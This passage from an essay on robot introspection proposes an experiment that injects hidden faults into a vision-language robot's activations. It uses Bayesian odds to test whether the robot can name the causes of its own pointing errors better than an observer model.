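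Carlone says that robots need to know what they don't know before people can deploy them safely. UQ-DAAAM gives a robot a useful version of this knowledge, but it comes from a separate program that reads the probabilities and compares the captions. The captioning model itself doesn't report any doubt, and the score doesn't explain why a caption is wrong.

### Introspective explanations and rationalisations

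*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations from rationalisations. An explanation is introspective if it draws on the internal workings of the network that controls the car, and a rationalisation if it draws only on what that network did.

Their controller turns video into acceleration and steering, and produces an attention map of the parts of the picture that may have influenced its output. A separate network writes the explanation, such as that the car is stopping because the light is red. For introspective explanations, the researchers made this network attend to the same parts of the picture as the controller. For rationalisations, they gave it the controller's output and let it attend to any part of the picture.

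By this standard, REFLECT, AHA and ARMOR produce rationalisations. A rationalisation can still be true. If a car stops at a red light, a passenger can say that it stopped because of the light, and will probably be right.

The introspective version is also less introspective than its name suggests. An attention map shows where a network was looking, but little about how it interpreted what was there. The explanation network learned from people who watched dashcam videos and wrote down why the driver acted, so it gives reasons as an observer would. In the cup example, the map would probably highlight the green cup whether the robot had mistaken green for blue or had identified the colours correctly and misunderstood the request. An explanation could therefore refer to the correct part of the image and still name the wrong fault.

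### When the robot writes its plan first

Some robots write out their reasoning before they move, so an engineer can check whether the action matches the reasoning, and often it doesn't. In the mirror experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always named its robot's true colour at some point but usually failed to choose the matching cube.

Agreement between words and action can be just as misleading. The robot that walked into a trash can acted consistently with the model's text, which wrongly described the can as out of the robot's way.

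A consistency check would catch some of a pointing robot's faults and miss others. Suppose the blue cup is by the window and the green one is under the shelf. A robot that misjudges the colours might write "the blue cup is under the shelf" and point there, so the check would find no contradiction. A robot that goes wrong only when it produces the coordinates would write "the blue cup is by the window" and then point at the shelf. An engineer who saw that contradiction would know roughly where to look for the fault without asking the robot anything.

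She can also test whether the written plan affects where the robot points. If she changes "by the window" to "under the shelf" before the robot points, and it then points under the shelf, the plan helps to steer the arm. A later explanation that repeats the plan may well be accurate. But anyone could have read the plan, so it gives the robot no advantage over an observer.

Explanations like these can be accurate and useful to a repair engineer, and they can double the rate at which a robot recovers from its mistakes, even if the robot doesn't introspect. So a robot's success at explaining ordinary failures can't show that it introspects. A test for introspection needs faults that leave no trace an outsider could use to diagnose them.

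### Three hidden faults and a bad arm

An engineer could create such faults in the constructed robot by altering its activations. She needs a robot in which one open model does both the pointing and the talking. She also needs photographs of two cups on which the robot normally points correctly. Half of the photographs should show a shadow across the green cup. In each trial she introduces one of four faults.

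| Fault | What the engineer changes | Where the coordinates lie | A true explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The colour patterns of the two cups, which she exchanges while the model processes the picture | Green cup | "I took the green cup for the blue one" |
| Reference | The internal state over the words of the request, so that they pick out the green cup | Green cup | "I had the colours right but went for the wrong cup" |
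| Localisation | The internal state that produces the location | Green cup | "I had the right cup but gave the wrong position" |
| Arm | The motor commands | Blue cup | "I gave the right position and the arm missed" |

She has to check that each change causes the fault it is named after. In separate runs, she can ask the altered model what colour the cup under the shelf is and which cup the person wanted. With a recognition fault it should get the colour wrong, with a reference fault it should get only the request wrong, and with a localisation fault it should get both right. She must leave these questions out of the real trials, because the answers would reveal the fault.

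The three internal faults must also produce identical output. A reference fault might make the model label its point "green cup", for example, and so reveal the fault. The engineer therefore keeps only photographs for which all three faults lead to exactly the same text, with the same coordinates on the green cup and the label "blue cup". Then she assigns the faults at random, equally often. Any observer who sees only the photograph, the request and the robot's output can do no better than guess among the internal faults, so its expected accuracy on them is one third.

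A trial then runs as follows:

1. The robot receives the picture and the request, and points, while the engineer alters its activations.
2. She stops the alteration but leaves the robot's stored activations in place.
3. She tells the robot that it pointed at the green cup and asks why.
4. The robot explains in its own words.
5. It then chooses a cause from a list. If it answers "I don't know", she records that and asks for its best guess.
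6. An observer model receives the same picture and text, and answers the same questions.

The engineer stops the alteration before asking the question because an injected pattern can supply words directly, as may have happened in some of the experiments on injected thoughts. Even then, the stored activations still contain traces of the colour patterns, which could make the robot more inclined to talk about colour. The engineer can reduce this risk by labelling the causes with letters and shuffling the letters on every trial, since a trace of "blue" has no obvious tendency to produce the letter C.

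The best observer is an exact copy of the robot's model that has the same conversation but receives no injection. The fault exists only in the original's activations, so the copy has all of the robot's knowledge and habits but not the fault. If the robot names the cause more often than its copy does, the difference must come from what the engineer changed. A copy is no use for testing predictions of ordinary answers, because in that case nothing distinguishes it from the original.

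She can run a similar check on the robot itself by deleting its stored activations and having the software recompute them from the conversation. This removes the fault but leaves the words unchanged, so the robot's accuracy should fall to one third. If it doesn't, the text contains a clue, and she has to find it before she trusts any of the results.

In the arm fault, the model's coordinates were right and its activations were normal, so it can learn of the miss only from a new photograph that shows the finger at the green cup. Given that photograph, the robot and the observer model should do equally well, since both can see that the finger doesn't match the coordinates. If the robot does better, it is probably just better at reading photographs, which could inflate its other scores too. Without the photograph or the complaint, neither should be able to detect the miss.

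The engineer also needs to run trials without a fault, in which she falsely tells the robot that it pointed at the green cup, to measure how often it reports an error it didn't make.

The engineer can use the shadows to check the cause the constructed robot gives for its mistake. Shadows appear equally often with every fault and cause none of them, so if the robot says "I mistook the green cup for the blue one because of the shadow" after a recognition fault, it is right about the mistake but wrong about the cause. The engineer can count how often the robot blames a shadow when there is one in the picture, and do the same for the observer model.

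### One good answer and five

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot has access to the cause of its pointing errors. How far should a single plausible explanation change her mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer in odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not }A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not }A)}$$

Here $A$ is the claim that the robot has access and $E$ is the evidence. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a robot with access would produce a sentence like the constructed one 90% of the time after such an error. A robot without access would produce it 80% of the time, because the picture, the complaint and ordinary habits of speech all suggest it. The engineer starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability to about 11%.

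The hidden faults do much better, because guessing is so unlikely to succeed. Suppose that a robot with access would name the right internal fault 70% of the time and that a robot without it would do so a third of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds by 2.1. After five correct answers in five independent trials,

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2.1^5 \approx 4.5$$

which is a probability of about 82%. A wrong answer counts against access, since a robot without it is wrong more often. It multiplies the odds by 0.3 divided by two thirds, or 0.45. The table starts from 10% in every row.

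| Evidence | The odds change by a factor of | Probability that the robot has access |
|---|---|---|
| One plausible explanation | 1.125 | 11% |
| 5 correct out of 5 | 41 | 82% |
| 5 correct out of 6 | 18 | 67% |
| 14 correct out of 20 | 269 | 97% |
| 5 correct out of 5, but the observer model gets 60% right | 2.2 | 19% |

The last row shows why the engineer matches the outputs so carefully. If an observer can usually work out the fault from the outputs, five correct answers from the robot are almost no evidence of introspection, because the robot could have done the same.

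The trials also have to be independent. Five questions about one fault don't count as five trials, because a robot that guessed "recognition" once will probably repeat that answer. Each trial needs its own photograph, a newly drawn fault and a new conversation. The engineer shouldn't tell the robot whether it was right, because the robot could then learn which kind of disturbance goes with which answer.

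A real robot might have some access and still score well below 70%. With 300 trials, a guesser would rarely score above 39%, so a score of 45% would be good evidence of a weak ability. The engineer should also look at the results for each type of fault separately. A robot that always said "I mistook the green cup for the blue one" would be right after every recognition fault but score only one third overall, so a test that used only recognition faults would make it look perfect.

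### Access without a thought about oneself

A robot that did better than its copy on these trials would have privileged access to its own faults, but it still might not represent any of its states as its own.

After a recognition fault, the robot's stored picture still has the wrong colours. When the engineer says "you pointed at the green cup", the robot can check that picture, find a blue cup where it pointed, and conclude that it must have the colour wrong. After a reference fault, the stored colours agree with what the engineer says, but the stored request seems to be for the green cup. After a localisation fault, the stored colours and request are both correct, so the position must be wrong. The robot could therefore name all three faults by comparing its stored information about cups and requests with what the person says. This resembles the transparency view of how people know what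 they see, and it doesn't require a second-order representation.

The engineer could test for this route by repairing the stored picture after the robot points but before she asks her question. If the robot can no longer identify recognition faults, its earlier answers depended on consulting the picture again. If it still can, the information must also have reached some other part of its state, perhaps the part that produced the coordinates. Even then, a simple rule could link the disturbance to the answer, so she would still need the evidence of second-order representation that Singh and colleagues ask for.

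A score of one third would be hard to interpret too. The robot might notice that something was wrong but be unable to say what, as apparently happened with Qwen when it kept guessing "apple". It might have the information but deny having it because of its training. Or the altered activations might be so unlike those in normal use that the robot can't describe them.

That last possibility also limits what a good score would mean outside the laboratory. An ordinary recognition error may come from bad light rather than exchanged colour patterns, and may leave nothing unusual to detect. The engineer could make her faults more natural by recording the robot's activations on photographs that made it confuse the cups, and inserting those recordings into trials with clear photographs. The robot would then have to recognise its own typical mistake without the bad light that usually comes with it.
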